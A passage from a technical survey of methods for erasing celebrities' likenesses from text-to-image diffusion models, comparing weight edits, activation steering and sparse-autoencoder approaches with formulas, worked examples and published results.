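The length of the list of retained artists may explain why UCE does so badly in other groups' comparisons. Lu and colleagues also used UCE to erase 100 artists, but they listed only 100 to retain, and the CLIP score fell to 19.17. The two tests used different artists, but their scores before editing were nearly the same. A provider that wants to erase 100 people with UCE would probably need to list many hundreds of others to retain.

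### MACE: cleaning up the other words

UCE edits the name's last token, whereas MACE, short for mass concept erasure, starts with the traces of the name in other words. It pairs the embedding of "walking" in "Bill Clinton walking" with the embedding of the same word in "a person walking" and finds the matrix W′ that minimises

Σ ‖W′ e_f − W e_g‖² + λ₁ Σ ‖W′ e_p − W e_p‖²

where e_f is the embedding of a word next to the name, e_g is the embedding of the same word next to "a person", and e_p is an embedding to protect. This is the UCE problem with different entries, so it has the same kind of solution. The protected embeddings come from the captions of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and from the names of celebrities to retain.

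This step deliberately leaves the name's own key and value unchanged, so it can't fully stop the model from producing the person. After Lu and colleagues applied only this step to 100 celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4, GIPHY's detector still recognised them in 67.79% of pictures.

### One small addition for each person

MACE next trains a separate LoRA for each target. It generates eight pictures of the person, and a segmentation program called Grounded-SAM marks the area that the person occupies. The program then adds noise to a picture, runs the model on it and computes

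L = Σ_i Σ_l ‖A_i,l ⊙ M‖²

where A_i,l is the attention map of the name's i-th token in layer l. The mask M is 1 over the person and 0 elsewhere. Forget-Me-Not uses nearly the same loss, but without a mask. With the mask, training reduces attention to the name only where the person appears. The LoRA has rank 1, so it adds just 1,088 numbers to a 768 by 320 matrix, and training takes 50 steps.

An attention loss trains the value matrices only indirectly, but it affects them strongly. When Lu and colleagues trained only the value matrices for 50 steps, recognition of the 100 erased celebrities fell to 0.77%, but recognition of the retained ones also fell, to 38.65%. Training only the key matrices gave 12.72% for the erased celebrities and 80.54% for the retained ones. Training both worked best overall, with 4.31% and 84.56%.

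### Sparing everyone else called Bill

To spare people who share a name with a target, such as Bill Murray when the target is Bill Clinton, MACE trains mostly on the later denoising steps, where the individual face is supposed to take shape. It draws the noise level t from the distribution

ξ(t) = (1/Z) · [ σ(γ(t − 200)) − σ(γ(t − 400)) ]

where σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), γ is 0.05 and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The result is a plateau between 200 and 400 on a scale of 1,000, with steep sides. A level of 300 is about 150 times as likely as a level of 500, and levels near 1,000, where generation begins, practically never occur.

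### Merging the additions

The last step combines the LoRAs. The simplest way is to add a weighted sum of them to W′, but they then interfere with one another. MACE instead uses each LoRA's output as a goal for a new matrix W*, which minimises

Σ_i Σ_j ‖W* e_j − (W′ + ΔW_i) e_j‖² + λ₂ Σ ‖W* e_p − W e_p‖²

Here ΔW_i is the LoRA for person i, and the embeddings e_j come from prompts that name this person. W* should act like Clinton's LoRA on prompts about Clinton and like the original matrix on protected embeddings. This is another least-squares problem with a closed-form solution. In the finished model, one ordinary matrix replaces each old one, so there are no separate additions that a user could delete.

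Lu and colleagues measured what each part contributes when they erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Version | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| Cleaning the other words only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| With LoRAs, merged by weighted sum | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| With LoRAs, merged by formula | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full MACE, with selected noise levels | 4.31% | 84.56% |

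The weighted sum erases the targets almost perfectly, but it also makes most of the retained celebrities unrecognisable. Choosing the noise levels improves both erasure and retention, which fits the idea that a face becomes individual late in the run but doesn't prove it. As Lu and colleagues note, concentrating 50 training steps on a narrow range also makes training more efficient, and this could explain part of the improvement. They found only small gains when the targets had no names in common.

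### What the celebrity test covers

The same researchers also ran tests that erased one celebrity (Melania Trump), five celebrities and ten celebrities. They report those results only as a plot, in which MACE's overall score declines between 10 and 100 people. For the test with 100, they generated 2,500 pictures of erased people and 2,500 of retained people, with 25 pictures of each person. They used five kinds of prompt, including a portrait, a sketch and a photo at a public event.

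The 84.56% figure for retained people probably understates the damage to celebrities in general, because the 100 people in that group are the same people whose names MACE protects in its formulas. As the worked example shows, an edit can leave everyone on the protected list unchanged and still affect someone who isn't on it, and the test included no such people.

Every prompt in the celebrity test also contained the person's name. Lu and colleagues tested synonyms only for objects, arguing that celebrities have less clear-cut synonyms. They erased ten kinds of object, including airplanes and cats, one at a time. When prompts used synonyms such as "aircraft", recognition of the erased object fell from 83.64% to 10.53% on average. The nearest equivalent for a person would be a nickname or a description such as "the 42nd US president", and the object results are weak evidence of how well MACE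 handles either.

### Erasing repeatedly

In the first version of the worked example, the edited matrix still has an inverse, so the embedding (−0.33, 1.33) now produces (1, 0), the target's original output. RECE (Gong et al., 2024) addresses this problem. According to *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026), after a UCE edit it generates prompts that bring the erased concept back, then edits the model against those prompts too.

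Each round adds more embeddings to the erasure list, and erasing them changes the same matrix that the retained people depend on. This should increase the damage, and in a test with celebrities it mostly did. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the celebrity experiment in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, including its own. The table gives the share of pictures in which GIPHY's detector recognised erased and retained people, in that order. The last two columns show the CLIP score on ordinary captions and the time needed, both for erasing 100 people.

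| Method | 10 people erased | 50 people erased | 100 people erased | CLIP score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.0% / 89.7% | 93.1% / 89.7% | 90.2% / 89.7% | 26.5 | – |
| UCE | 0.2% / 71.2% | 0.0% / 31.9% | 0.0% / 20.9% | 13.5 | 2.1 s |
| RECE | 0.3% / 67.4% | 1.0% / 19.8% | 2.4% / 23.7% | 12.1 | 11.0 s |
| MACE | 1.6% / 87.7% | 3.4% / 84.3% | 4.8% / 80.2% | 24.8 | 1,736 s |
| SPEED | 1.8% / 89.1% | 3.5% / 88.5% | 5.9% / 85.5% | 26.2 | 5.0 s |

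CLIP scores for models edited with UCE and RECE fell to about half the original, and after 50 or more erasures the models had largely lost the ability to draw what a caption describes. The detector found almost none of the erased celebrities, but with images this damaged, that is little evidence that the methods work. RECE badly damaged ordinary pictures after only ten erasures, with a CLIP score of 16.8, compared with 24.1 for UCE. However, the test doesn't measure how well RECE resists deliberate attempts to bring a concept back, which is its main purpose.

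The results for MACE agree well with those of Lu and colleagues, despite a different sampler and fewer pictures. In both tests, erasing 100 people with MACE made the retained people about 10% less recognisable. With SPEED, the loss was about 5%.

### Moving only in free directions

UCE weighs erasure against preservation, so retained people usually move a little. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove a lower limit on this movement. Suppose that the edit has a single target c, and let N be the second bracket in the UCE formula. If a retained person p satisfies

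pᵀ N⁻¹ c ≥ λ · cᵀ N⁻¹ c

for some positive λ, then p's output moves at least λ times as far as the target's. In the worked example with two retained people, λ is 0.22 for the person at (0.8, 0.6), who does indeed move 22% as far as the target. The list reduces the damage to this person from 35%, but can't prevent it.

SPEED turns preservation from a goal into a requirement. It allows only updates Δ for which ΔC₀ = 0, where the columns of C₀ are the retained embeddings. Such updates use only the null space, the directions at right angles to every retained embedding. A projection matrix P restricts the update to these directions, and SPEED minimises

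‖(W + ΔP) C₁ − W C_*‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

where C₁ holds the targets and C_* their replacements. The last term keeps the update small.

In the worked example, the person at (0.6, 0.8) leaves one free direction, (0.8, −0.6). The first UCE solution happens to use only this direction, which is why that person didn't move. With both retained people on the list, no free direction remains, and the method couldn't erase the target. In a real model, the number of free directions is 768 minus the number of independent retained embeddings. A hundred retained people leave plenty of free directions, but many hundreds leave few. When few remain, AlphaEdit, an earlier null-space method for language models, treats some occupied directions as free, which damages retained concepts again.

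Li and colleagues deal with this by choosing the list carefully. They first calculate how far each retained concept would move if the edit protected nothing, and drop those that would move less than average. To cover more cases, they then add copies of the remaining embeddings, altered slightly in directions that barely change W's output. They also keep the outputs for the start-of-text symbol and the empty prompt fixed, because both affect every picture.

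When SPEED erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, these refinements reduced the change in pictures in four other artists' styles from 50.43 to 29.35, measured by Fréchet distance (lower is better). Shortening the list contributed the most to this improvement. UCE needs hundreds of retained artists, but it uses its list differently. A longer list in UCE gives preservation more weight, whereas each independent entry in SPEED removes a direction in which the edit could move.

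### Choosing the replacement by projection

The double-projection method of Zhang and colleagues uses a null space too, but it can also calculate the replacement. The user names several safe concepts, and the method takes the part of the target's embedding that lies in the space they span:

c* = S (SᵀS)⁺ Sᵀ c

where the columns of S are the safe concepts and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which works even if some of them overlap. For Brad Pitt, the safe concepts might be "man", "actor" and "blond hair". The result is the closest safe point to the target, so the matrix usually has to change less than with a fixed replacement such as "person". The method then makes this change within the null space of the retained concepts.

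Zhang and colleagues' main tests involve objects and artistic styles, not people. They erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier still recognised the erased object in 0.8% of pictures on average, compared with 7.8% for UCE, and accuracy on other objects fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. In FLUX, where they edited the embedding layers instead of cross-attention, the erased objects remained recognisable in 1.0% of pictures with their method and 23.9% with UCE. These results may not carry over to faces, because the closest safe point to an actor could preserve much of his appearance, and a partial likeness matters more for a person than for an object.

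In theory, the null-space guarantee keeps retained concepts from changing at all, but in the Stable Diffusion experiments they did change. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guarantee covers only the exact embeddings on the list, while in a real prompt a word's embedding also depends on its position and the words around it. SPEED has the same limitation. It can keep the output unchanged for one embedding of "Bill Murray", but "a sketch of Bill Murray" produces a slightly different embedding. This probably explains part of the remaining loss among retained celebrities.

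### Sparse matrices in larger models

The key and value matrices of cross-attention have 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in Stable Diffusion XL. Novello and Tonello observe that formula-based edits often become too weak in the larger model, and suggest that this is because the edits spread tiny changes over too many weights. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight:

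min L(W) + λ Σ |w|

where L is the UCE loss with an extra term that keeps W close to the original. The penalty rules out a one-step solution, so SPACE alternates between two simple operations, usually 1,000 times. It moves W a little in the direction that lowers L, then shifts every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets those that would cross zero to exactly zero. The whole procedure takes less than two minutes. In Stable Diffusion XL, 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights end up as zero, so SPACE removes most of the original matrices rather than just making a sparse change to them.

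This strengthens erasure but does considerable damage to other styles. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, CLIP still recognised it in 86% of pictures after UCE and in 72% after SPACE. But CLIP recognised Picasso's style, which was not a target, in 98% of pictures after UCE and only 58% after SPACE.

The extra sparsity step may not be worthwhile for people. Novello and Tonello erased Arnold Schwarzenegger, Keanu Reeves, Marilyn Monroe and three other celebrities from Juggernaut-XL, a model based on Stable Diffusion XL. They show example pictures but no measurements, and conclude that erasing celebrities often doesn't require sparsity. They reason that a famous person affects a small, well-defined part of the picture, whereas a style affects all of it.

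### Editing the text encoder instead

A similar formula can edit the text encoder, changing the name's information before it reaches cross-attention. In *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) edit the encoder's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They first use gradient training to find a new output for each concept, so that both the text embedding and the predicted noise match those of the replacement. They then use a least-squares formula to update the weights for all the concepts at once. In one example, they update "US president" to produce Joe Biden. They report editing up to 1,000 concepts and argue that leaving the denoising network unchanged preserves image quality.

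If the model is public, a user could undo the erasure of a person without any training by replacing the edited encoder with CLIP's original, which is also public. Edits to cross-attention are a little harder to reverse this way because the user needs a copy of the unedited image model, but unedited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are just as easy to find.

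## Subtracting a person's direction during generation

The methods described so far change how the model turns a name into keys and values. Activation steering acts one stage later, subtracting a steering vector from the output each cross-attention layer passes to the image patches. It requires no gradient training, and a provider can choose which requests to apply it to.

### Finding the direction

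*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Ma and colleagues, 2025) finds the direction from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention the target. To erase the cartoon dog Snoopy, it uses 50 pairs such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a junco is a small bird). For a person, a pair could be "a man on the street, Brad Pitt" and "a man on the street".

The model generates a picture from each prompt, and both pictures in a pair start from the same noise. At every denoising step, a program records the output of every cross-attention layer, which is one vector for each patch. It averages these vectors over all patches and all pairs, separately for the prompts with the target and those without it. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

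s = (c₊ − c₋) / ‖c₊ − c₋‖

where c₊ is the average with the target and c₋ the average without it. The formula printed in the paper divides by the squared length, but the rest of the method assumes a vector of length one.

Each layer has its own vector for each step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, so a 50-step run uses 800 vectors. For Stable Diffusion XL, Gaintseva and colleagues took the vectors from a faster, one-step version of the model. Computing them from 50 pairs took about seven minutes.

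Subtracting the average for the second prompt, "a man on the street", cancels what pictures of men have in common. If the second prompt were only "a street", the vector would also encode the presence of a man, and steering would suppress men in general. Some unrelated content probably remains even with well-chosen pairs. When Gaintseva and colleagues generated pictures using the Snoopy vectors and no other information from a prompt, the model drew a boy with Snoopy.

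### Subtracting in proportion

During generation, CASteer replaces each patch's activation c with

c′ = c − β · max(s·c, 0) · s

The dot product s·c, called the alignment, estimates how much of the target the patch contains, and β sets the strength of the subtraction. In a portrait of Brad Pitt, patches on the face should have a high alignment and lose a lot, while background patches should lose little. Gaintseva and colleagues also subtracted the same amount from every patch in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the CLIP score for the word "Snoopy" fell only from 78.5 to 72.7. Subtracting in proportion to the alignment lowered it to 45.8.

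Suppose s = (0.6, 0.8) and a patch has the activation c = (2, 1). The alignment is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With β = 1, the new activation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its alignment is zero, so the activation no longer has any component along the target's direction. With β = 2, the result is (−0.4, −2.2). The alignment is now −2 and the length is still √5, because the operation has reflected the activation across the line perpendicular to s.

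Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2 and describe it as replacing information about the target with the same amount of its opposite. If the two prompts name an apple and a pear, this reflection turns apples into pears. But a face has no obvious opposite, so if the second prompt names only "a man", the reflection pushes the patch past the average man, away from Brad Pitt, and it is hard to predict what the model will draw.

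The extra strength also affects other concepts. *MidSteer* (2026) reports that when CASteer was used to erase Snoopy from Stable Diffusion XL, raising β from 1 to 2 lowered Snoopy's score from 55.8 to 47.0. It also changed pictures of Mickey Mouse considerably more, raising the Fréchet distance between those from the steered and unsteered models from 54.9 to 90.5.

The max in the formula, called clipping, leaves patches with a negative alignment unchanged. For example, the activation (−2, 0.5) has an alignment of −0.8. Without clipping, β = 2 would turn it into (−1.04, 1.78), whose alignment is +0.8, adding some of the target to a patch that had none. Clipping matters most at high strengths. When Gaintseva and colleagues erased nudity from SANA, another image model, raising β from 2 to 4 increased the number of exposed body parts from 9 to 21 without clipping, while the number stayed at 2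 with clipping.

### Turning steering into a weight edit

Each cross-attention layer ends with one more matrix, the output projection W_O. It turns a patch's weighted average of values, here written a, into the activation c = W_O a. Without clipping, the steering rule is linear and can also be written as a matrix:

c′ = (I − β s sᵀ) W_O a

Here I is the identity matrix, and s sᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries of s. A provider can therefore calculate (I − β s sᵀ) W_O once and save it in place of W_O. If the layer also adds a constant vector, that vector must be multiplied by I − β s sᵀ too. In the example with β = 2, I − β s sᵀ has rows (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28), and it turns (2, 1) into (−0.4, −2.2), as before.

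Merging makes steering suitable for models with public weights, because there is no separate steering code that a user could leave out. Generation also takes no longer than before. Like UCE, the merged method edits weights by a formula, but it changes a different matrix. With β = 2, the bracket is its own inverse, so multiplying by it again restores the original weights. This raises the question of whether such an edit removes anything.

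But a merged edit can't include clipping, because no single matrix can treat positive and negative alignments differently. It also has to use one vector per layer for the whole run, since the weights are the same at every step. Gaintseva and colleagues tested a setting with both limits, using only vectors from the first denoising step and no clipping. Erasure was nearly as strong, with a score for Snoopy in Stable Diffusion 1.4 of 48.6, compared with 45.8 for separate vectors at each step. The side effects were larger for some concepts. For pictures of a legislator, the Fréchet distance rose from 40.9 to 62.8. *SHIFT* (2026) also reports that a single first-step vector works about as well as separate ones in FLUX.

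First-step vectors might work less well for people than for Snoopy, whose distinctive outline the model draws early. If a face becomes recognizable as a particular person only later in generation, as the evidence from MACE and *UIFace* suggests, the first step may contain little that distinguishes Paul Walker from Paul Wesley.

Merging several people can fail if two of them have nearly the same steering vector. Reflecting an activation twice along the same direction returns it to where it started, so the second reflection would largely undo the first. Gaintseva and colleagues avoid this by first making the vectors perpendicular to one another. They erased Snoopy and Mickey together this way, without clipping, and the scores fell from 78.5 to 52.5 for Snoopy and from 74.7 to 55.8 for Mickey.

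### The Snoopy test

In the main test of CASteer on a specific character, Gaintseva and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the change to five retained concepts: Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, a dog and a legislator. They put each concept into 80 prompt templates and generated ten pictures per prompt, or 800 per concept. The table compares CASteer with three training methods, ESD, SPM and DoCo. A lower Snoopy score means stronger erasure, and a lower Fréchet distance means less change to a retained concept.

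| Method | Snoopy score | Mickey score | Mickey distance | Legislator distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.5 | 74.7 | – | – |
| ESD | 48.3 | 58.0 | 121.0 | 50.9 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.5 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 | 5.6 |
| CASteer without clipping | 45.8 | 70.4 | 93.0 | 40.9 |
| CASteer with clipping | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 37.1 |

CASteer erased Snoopy about as well as ESD and left Mickey much easier to recognise than ESD did. But DoCo did better overall because it came within a few points of CASteer on Snoopy and changed the retained concepts far less. CASteer changed even the pictures of legislators, who have little to do with Snoopy.

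In a user study, participants saw Snoopy in 3.3% of CASteer's pictures, 44.4% of SPM's and none of those from Receler, which trains small erasing modules. They also ranked the three methods by how much of Mickey remained, with SPM leaving the most and Receler the least.

### Indirect descriptions and real people

A prompt can produce a person without naming them, as "James Bond" did with Daniel Craig. Steering may work more reliably on such prompts than an edit that depends on the name. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026), which derives a weight edit from the same activations, explains that text embeddings reflect only the prompt's wording, while cross-attention activations also depend on the queries, and therefore on the image being generated. Two differently worded prompts that produce the same face should therefore have similar activations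 at the patches where the face appears.

Gaintseva and colleagues used CASteer and SPM to erase Mickey Mouse from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then prompted for him indirectly, as "A mouse from Disneyland" or Walt Disney's most popular character. Participants compared pairs of pictures, one from each method, and chose the one that showed less of Mickey. They chose CASteer in 84% of 185 comparisons and SPM in 2%, and judged that both had removed Mickey completely in the other 14%. When the prompts named Mickey, they chose CASteer in 58% of comparisons and SPM in 5%, and judged that both had removed him completely in 37%, so CASteer's advantage was larger for indirect descriptions. Because participants only compared the two methods, a picture from CASteer could be chosen and still show a recognisable Mickey.

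A theorem in the same paper also favours steering the activations. For small changes, any effect that a shift in the text embeddings has on the cross-attention outputs is also possible by changing those outputs directly, while the reverse often isn't true. This compares the best possible change of each kind, so it doesn't show that a single averaged direction is a good choice. An experiment with Snoopy gives more practical support. Steering the keys and values lowered the score from 74.3 to 62.8, and steering the outputs lowered it to 48.7. (The paper attributes this experiment to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the starting score matches the one for Stable Diffusion XL.)

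Gaintseva and colleagues report only example pictures for real people, with no measurements. In the most relevant example, they erased Robert Downey Jr. from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used the prompt "A picture of Iron Man actor". They show eight pictures from CASteer beside eight from DoCo and conclude that CASteer suppresses its targets more consistently. In other examples, they steered Stable Diffusion XL to draw Keanu Reeves when the prompt named Leonardo DiCaprio, while Brad Pitt and Barack Obama still looked like themselves. The pictures show that steering can work on faces, but measuring how often it fails would require a face recogniser and a larger sample.

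### Sparing what other concepts share

A steering vector for one person probably also contains features needed to generate other people, such as the general structure of a face. CASteer changes a patch only if its alignment with the vector is positive. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this rule separates a target from retained concepts. It selected 65% of the activations from retained concepts and missed 21% of those from the target. Raising the threshold above zero would spare more of the retained activations but miss more of the target's.

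These figures exaggerate the damage somewhat, since a patch with a small positive alignment changes only a little. But the damage can still be severe: when Wu and colleagues used the original direction to erase the video-game hedgehog Sonic, it also turned Snoopy, a character they meant to keep, into an ordinary dog.

Their method, RASteer, also computes steering vectors for the retained concepts. It then finds perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on that span the same space, and measures how much of the target's direction f lies in that space:

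o = Σ (u_i·f)²

The overlap o is 0 if the target's direction shares nothing with the retained ones and 1 if it lies entirely within their space. RASteer subtracts a fraction λ = 1 − o of the shared part from f and scales the result back to length one:

d = (f − λ Σ (u_i·f) u_i) / ‖f − λ Σ (u_i·f) u_i‖

The new direction d replaces s in CASteer's formula, so it determines both which patches change and how they change.

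If f = (0.6, 0.8) and the only retained direction is (1, 0), the shared part of f is (0.6, 0), the overlap is 0.6² = 0.36, and λ is 0.64. Subtracting 64% of the shared part leaves (0.216, 0.8), which is about (0.26, 0.97) after rescaling to length one. Subtracting all of it would give (0, 1). The table shows how each direction, with β = 2, changes the target patch from the earlier example and a retained patch at (1, 0).

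| Direction | Target patch, originally (2, 1) | Its alignment with f, originally 2 | Retained patch, originally (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | (0.28, −0.96) |
| RASteer, (0.26, 0.97) | (1.22, −1.87) | −0.76 | (0.86, −0.50) |
| All sharing removed, (0, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.4 | (1, 0) |

The original direction changes the retained patch drastically. Removing everything shared from that direction leaves the retained patch alone but weakens the erasure, because the shared direction also contains part of the target. The target patch then keeps its full 2 in the first position, and its alignment with f stays positive. RASteer's direction gives a result between these two. Wu and colleagues saw the same weak erasure in pictures, where Snoopy remained recognisable after they removed the whole shared part from Snoopy's direction.

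In Stable Diffusion 1.4, RASteer was better than CASteer at both erasing and preserving cartoon characters. A CLIP classifier recognised Snoopy, the character to be erased, in 98.3% of pictures from the unedited model, 35.0% after CASteer and 10.8% after RASteer. It recognised Mickey, which both methods were meant to preserve, in 94.6% of pictures after CASteer and 99.6% after RASteer, and Mickey's Fréchet distance was 180 after CASteer and 82 after RASteer. When Van Gogh's style was erased, RASteer was mainly better at preserving other styles. The classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in about a third of pictures after either method, but RASteer changed Picasso's style much less than CASteer did.

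Wu and colleagues didn't test RASteer on the faces of real people, which may be harder than cartoon characters because two middle-aged actors have much more in common than Snoopy and SpongeBob do. If the overlap were 0.9, RASteer would subtract only 10% of the shared part. The length of that part in the final direction would fall only from 0.95 to 0.94, so the retained people would have almost no protection. RASteer also represents the target by one direction in each layer, unlike methods that split an activation into many sparse features.

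RASteer uses clipping and a separate direction for each step, so a provider can't merge it into the weights in its current form. Like Carter's gate, it is easy to switch on and off, so it suits hosted models better than public ones.

### Measurements on celebrities

The idea of sparing shared directions does have some support from tests on real people, though with steering at a slightly different point. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, build on AdaVD, a method that subtracts a target's direction from the value vectors of the prompt's words. Their version, CARE, records the values t for the target and b₁ to b_M for a few retained concepts, and uses the direction

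d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

where the rows of B are the retained values. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that point in directions common among the retained concepts. A small γ gives those concepts strong protection. With a very large γ, the direction is the same as the target's own, and CARE becomes AdaVD.

Upman and colleagues erased three celebrities, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each cell below, the first number is the CLIP score for the erased person, on a different scale from the Snoopy scores. The second is the average Fréchet distance for four retained people, who are the other two targets plus Anne Hathaway and Tom Cruise. Lower is better for both.

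| Erased person | Unedited | MACE | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | 30.8 / – | 25.0 / 72.5 | 20.7 / 7.8 | 18.4 / 4.7 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 27.7 / – | 19.5 / 73.8 | 19.9 / 6.8 | 17.7 / 5.0 |
| Melania Trump | 29.8 / – | 20.7 / 73.5 | 23.3 / 6.6 | 21.9 / 5.4 |

CARE erased all three people more strongly than AdaVD did and changed the others less on average. The improvement was smallest for Melania Trump. Upman and colleagues say her direction overlaps more with those of other faces. MACE erased her better than either steering method.

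The distances probably make MACE look worse than it is. They compare each picture with those from the unedited model, so a new pose or background counts as damage even if the person is still easy to recognise. In the tests with GIPHY's detector, most retained celebrities were still recognisable after MACE. Upman and colleagues didn't use a face recogniser to score the erased people, so they could have missed a partial likeness.

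The strength of the protection needs careful adjustment. In a smaller test with Bruce Lee, γ = 0.2 gave a score of 17.2, but halving γ to 0.1 made the erasure fail almost completely, with a score of 30.0, close to that of the unedited model.

The choice of retained concepts also mattered. When they were closely related to Bruce Lee, the score rose from 17.2 to 22.9, and pictures of Tom Cruise changed more. Upman and colleagues attribute the weaker erasure to overlap, because the method protects part of the target when the retained concepts are too similar to it. A provider therefore can't spare a target's lookalikes simply by adding them to the retained concepts.

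## Suppressing sparse features tied to a person

A steering vector for one person also contains features shared with other people, and a sparse autoencoder might separate the two. This small network rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Ideally, some of those features would respond to only one person, so suppressing them would not affect anyone else. Researchers have attached sparse autoencoders to the denoising network and to the text encoder, but only a few of their tests involve real people.

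### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations of an image model whose own weights stay fixed. An encoder turns each activation x into a longer vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) ),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation x̂ is therefore the offset b plus at most k directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². A small extra loss term revives features that have stopped activating.

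The autoencoder in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* has 524,288 features and uses 64 of them at a time to describe an activation of 768 numbers. With so few features per activation, training favours features that represent patterns whose parts often occur together, such as a famous name or face. Novello and Tonello suggest that a celebrity affects a small, well-defined part of the picture, which is consistent with this account.

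But training doesn't guarantee one feature per person, because the autoencoder learns its features without labels. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds labels to the training to keep a single concept from being spread over several features. An autoencoder is also unlikely to learn a separate feature for someone who hardly appears in its training data, as is true of most private individuals.

### SAeUron: features in the denoising network

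In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) attached each autoencoder after a cross-attention block in the denoising network. They tested the method on an existing version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been trained on images from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 styles. They trained the autoencoders on activations from all 50 denoising steps for 81,600 prompts, treating each image patch as a separate example.

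SAeUron finds a target's features by comparing activations with and without the target. A feature's score is its share of total feature strength when the target is present, minus its share when the target is absent. A feature that accounts for 5% of the total in pictures of cats and 1% in other pictures scores 0.04 for cats. Very few features score high. Cywiński and Deja selected only 1.9 per object on average, which were enough to identify the object at most denoising steps.

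During generation, SAeUron changes a selected feature wherever its strength f exceeds its usual average:

f′ = γ · μ · f

Here μ is the feature's average strength for the target, and γ is a negative number. With γ = −1 and μ = 2, a strength of 3 becomes −6. The decoder then turns the altered features back into an activation.

This worked better for styles than for objects. A classifier failed to recognise the erased style in 96.8% of pictures and the erased object in 84.2%. When the target was an object, the classifier still recognised other objects in 90.1% of pictures but the requested style in only 76.8%. If a person behaves more like an object than like a style, the object results are more relevant, and they don't support the idea that localised targets are easier to suppress. SAeUron's tests don't include named people. *EraseSAE* (2026) applies sparse features to celebrities, but in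 generated video.

### Good detectors, poor controls

A feature that detects a target well may not be a good way to change it. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) measured how SAeUron's negative strengths change activations. At a typical setting, 27.6% of the values fell outside their original range. Vector lengths, normally around 100, reached 1,000 in some patches. This is unsurprising, since the decoder was trained on features that are normally zero or positive, and a strength of −6 is unlike anything in that training.

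A vision-language model found visible artefacts in 57% of SAeUron's pictures, compared with 2% of the unedited model's. Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to locate the target, and replaced each patch containing it, along with the patch's immediate neighbours, with patches from elsewhere in the same picture. Artefacts fell to 16.3% of pictures, while erasure was nearly as strong, at 85.4% compared with 87.2% for SAeUron in the same test.

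For humans, one of the benchmark's 20 object classes, the replacement method did not reduce artefacts, which appeared in 31.4% of pictures with either method. In a close-up portrait, most patches outside the face show hair, clothing or background, so copying them over the face would probably destroy it rather than replace it with someone else's.

Cywiński and Deja found that prompts optimised to bring back the target barely weakened SAeUron. But when Cassano and colleagues later tested it against such an attack, the share of pictures without the erased object fell from 83.7% to 34.2%.

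Studies of language models had already found that sparse features are better for detecting concepts than for steering them. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders only as probes to audit image models after erasure.

Sparse features can also guide a change to the weights. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the denoising network until the target's features are close to zero and all other features keep their original strengths. The finished model doesn't need the autoencoder, so it has no separate part for a user to switch off. When *PEAK* erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of Snoopy fell from 94.8% to zero, while recognition of other concepts stayed at about 95%. The tests covered cartoon characters, nudity and Van Gogh's style, but not real people.

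### Concept Steerers: features in the text encoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, attach the autoencoder to the text encoder instead. The user describes the target in words, and the method calculates

x′ = x + λ W_dec z_C

where x is the text encoder's activation for the prompt, z_C holds the features of the user's description, and λ is the strength, negative for suppression. The edit takes place once per prompt instead of at every denoising step, and adds about 0.14 seconds per picture. Many image models share the same few text encoders, so one autoencoder can serve several of them.

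In Stable Diffusion 1.4, with λ = −0.5, the share of pictures showing nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36% on a standard set of prompts. Kim and Ghadiyaram also tested violence and photographic styles, but not people.

The formula looks risky when the target is a person. It subtracts the same vector from every prompt, even those unrelated to the target, and no step excludes from that vector the features that the target shares with other people. The features of "Barack Obama" probably include some for men, politicians and portraits, so subtracting them all could also damage pictures of Joe Biden.

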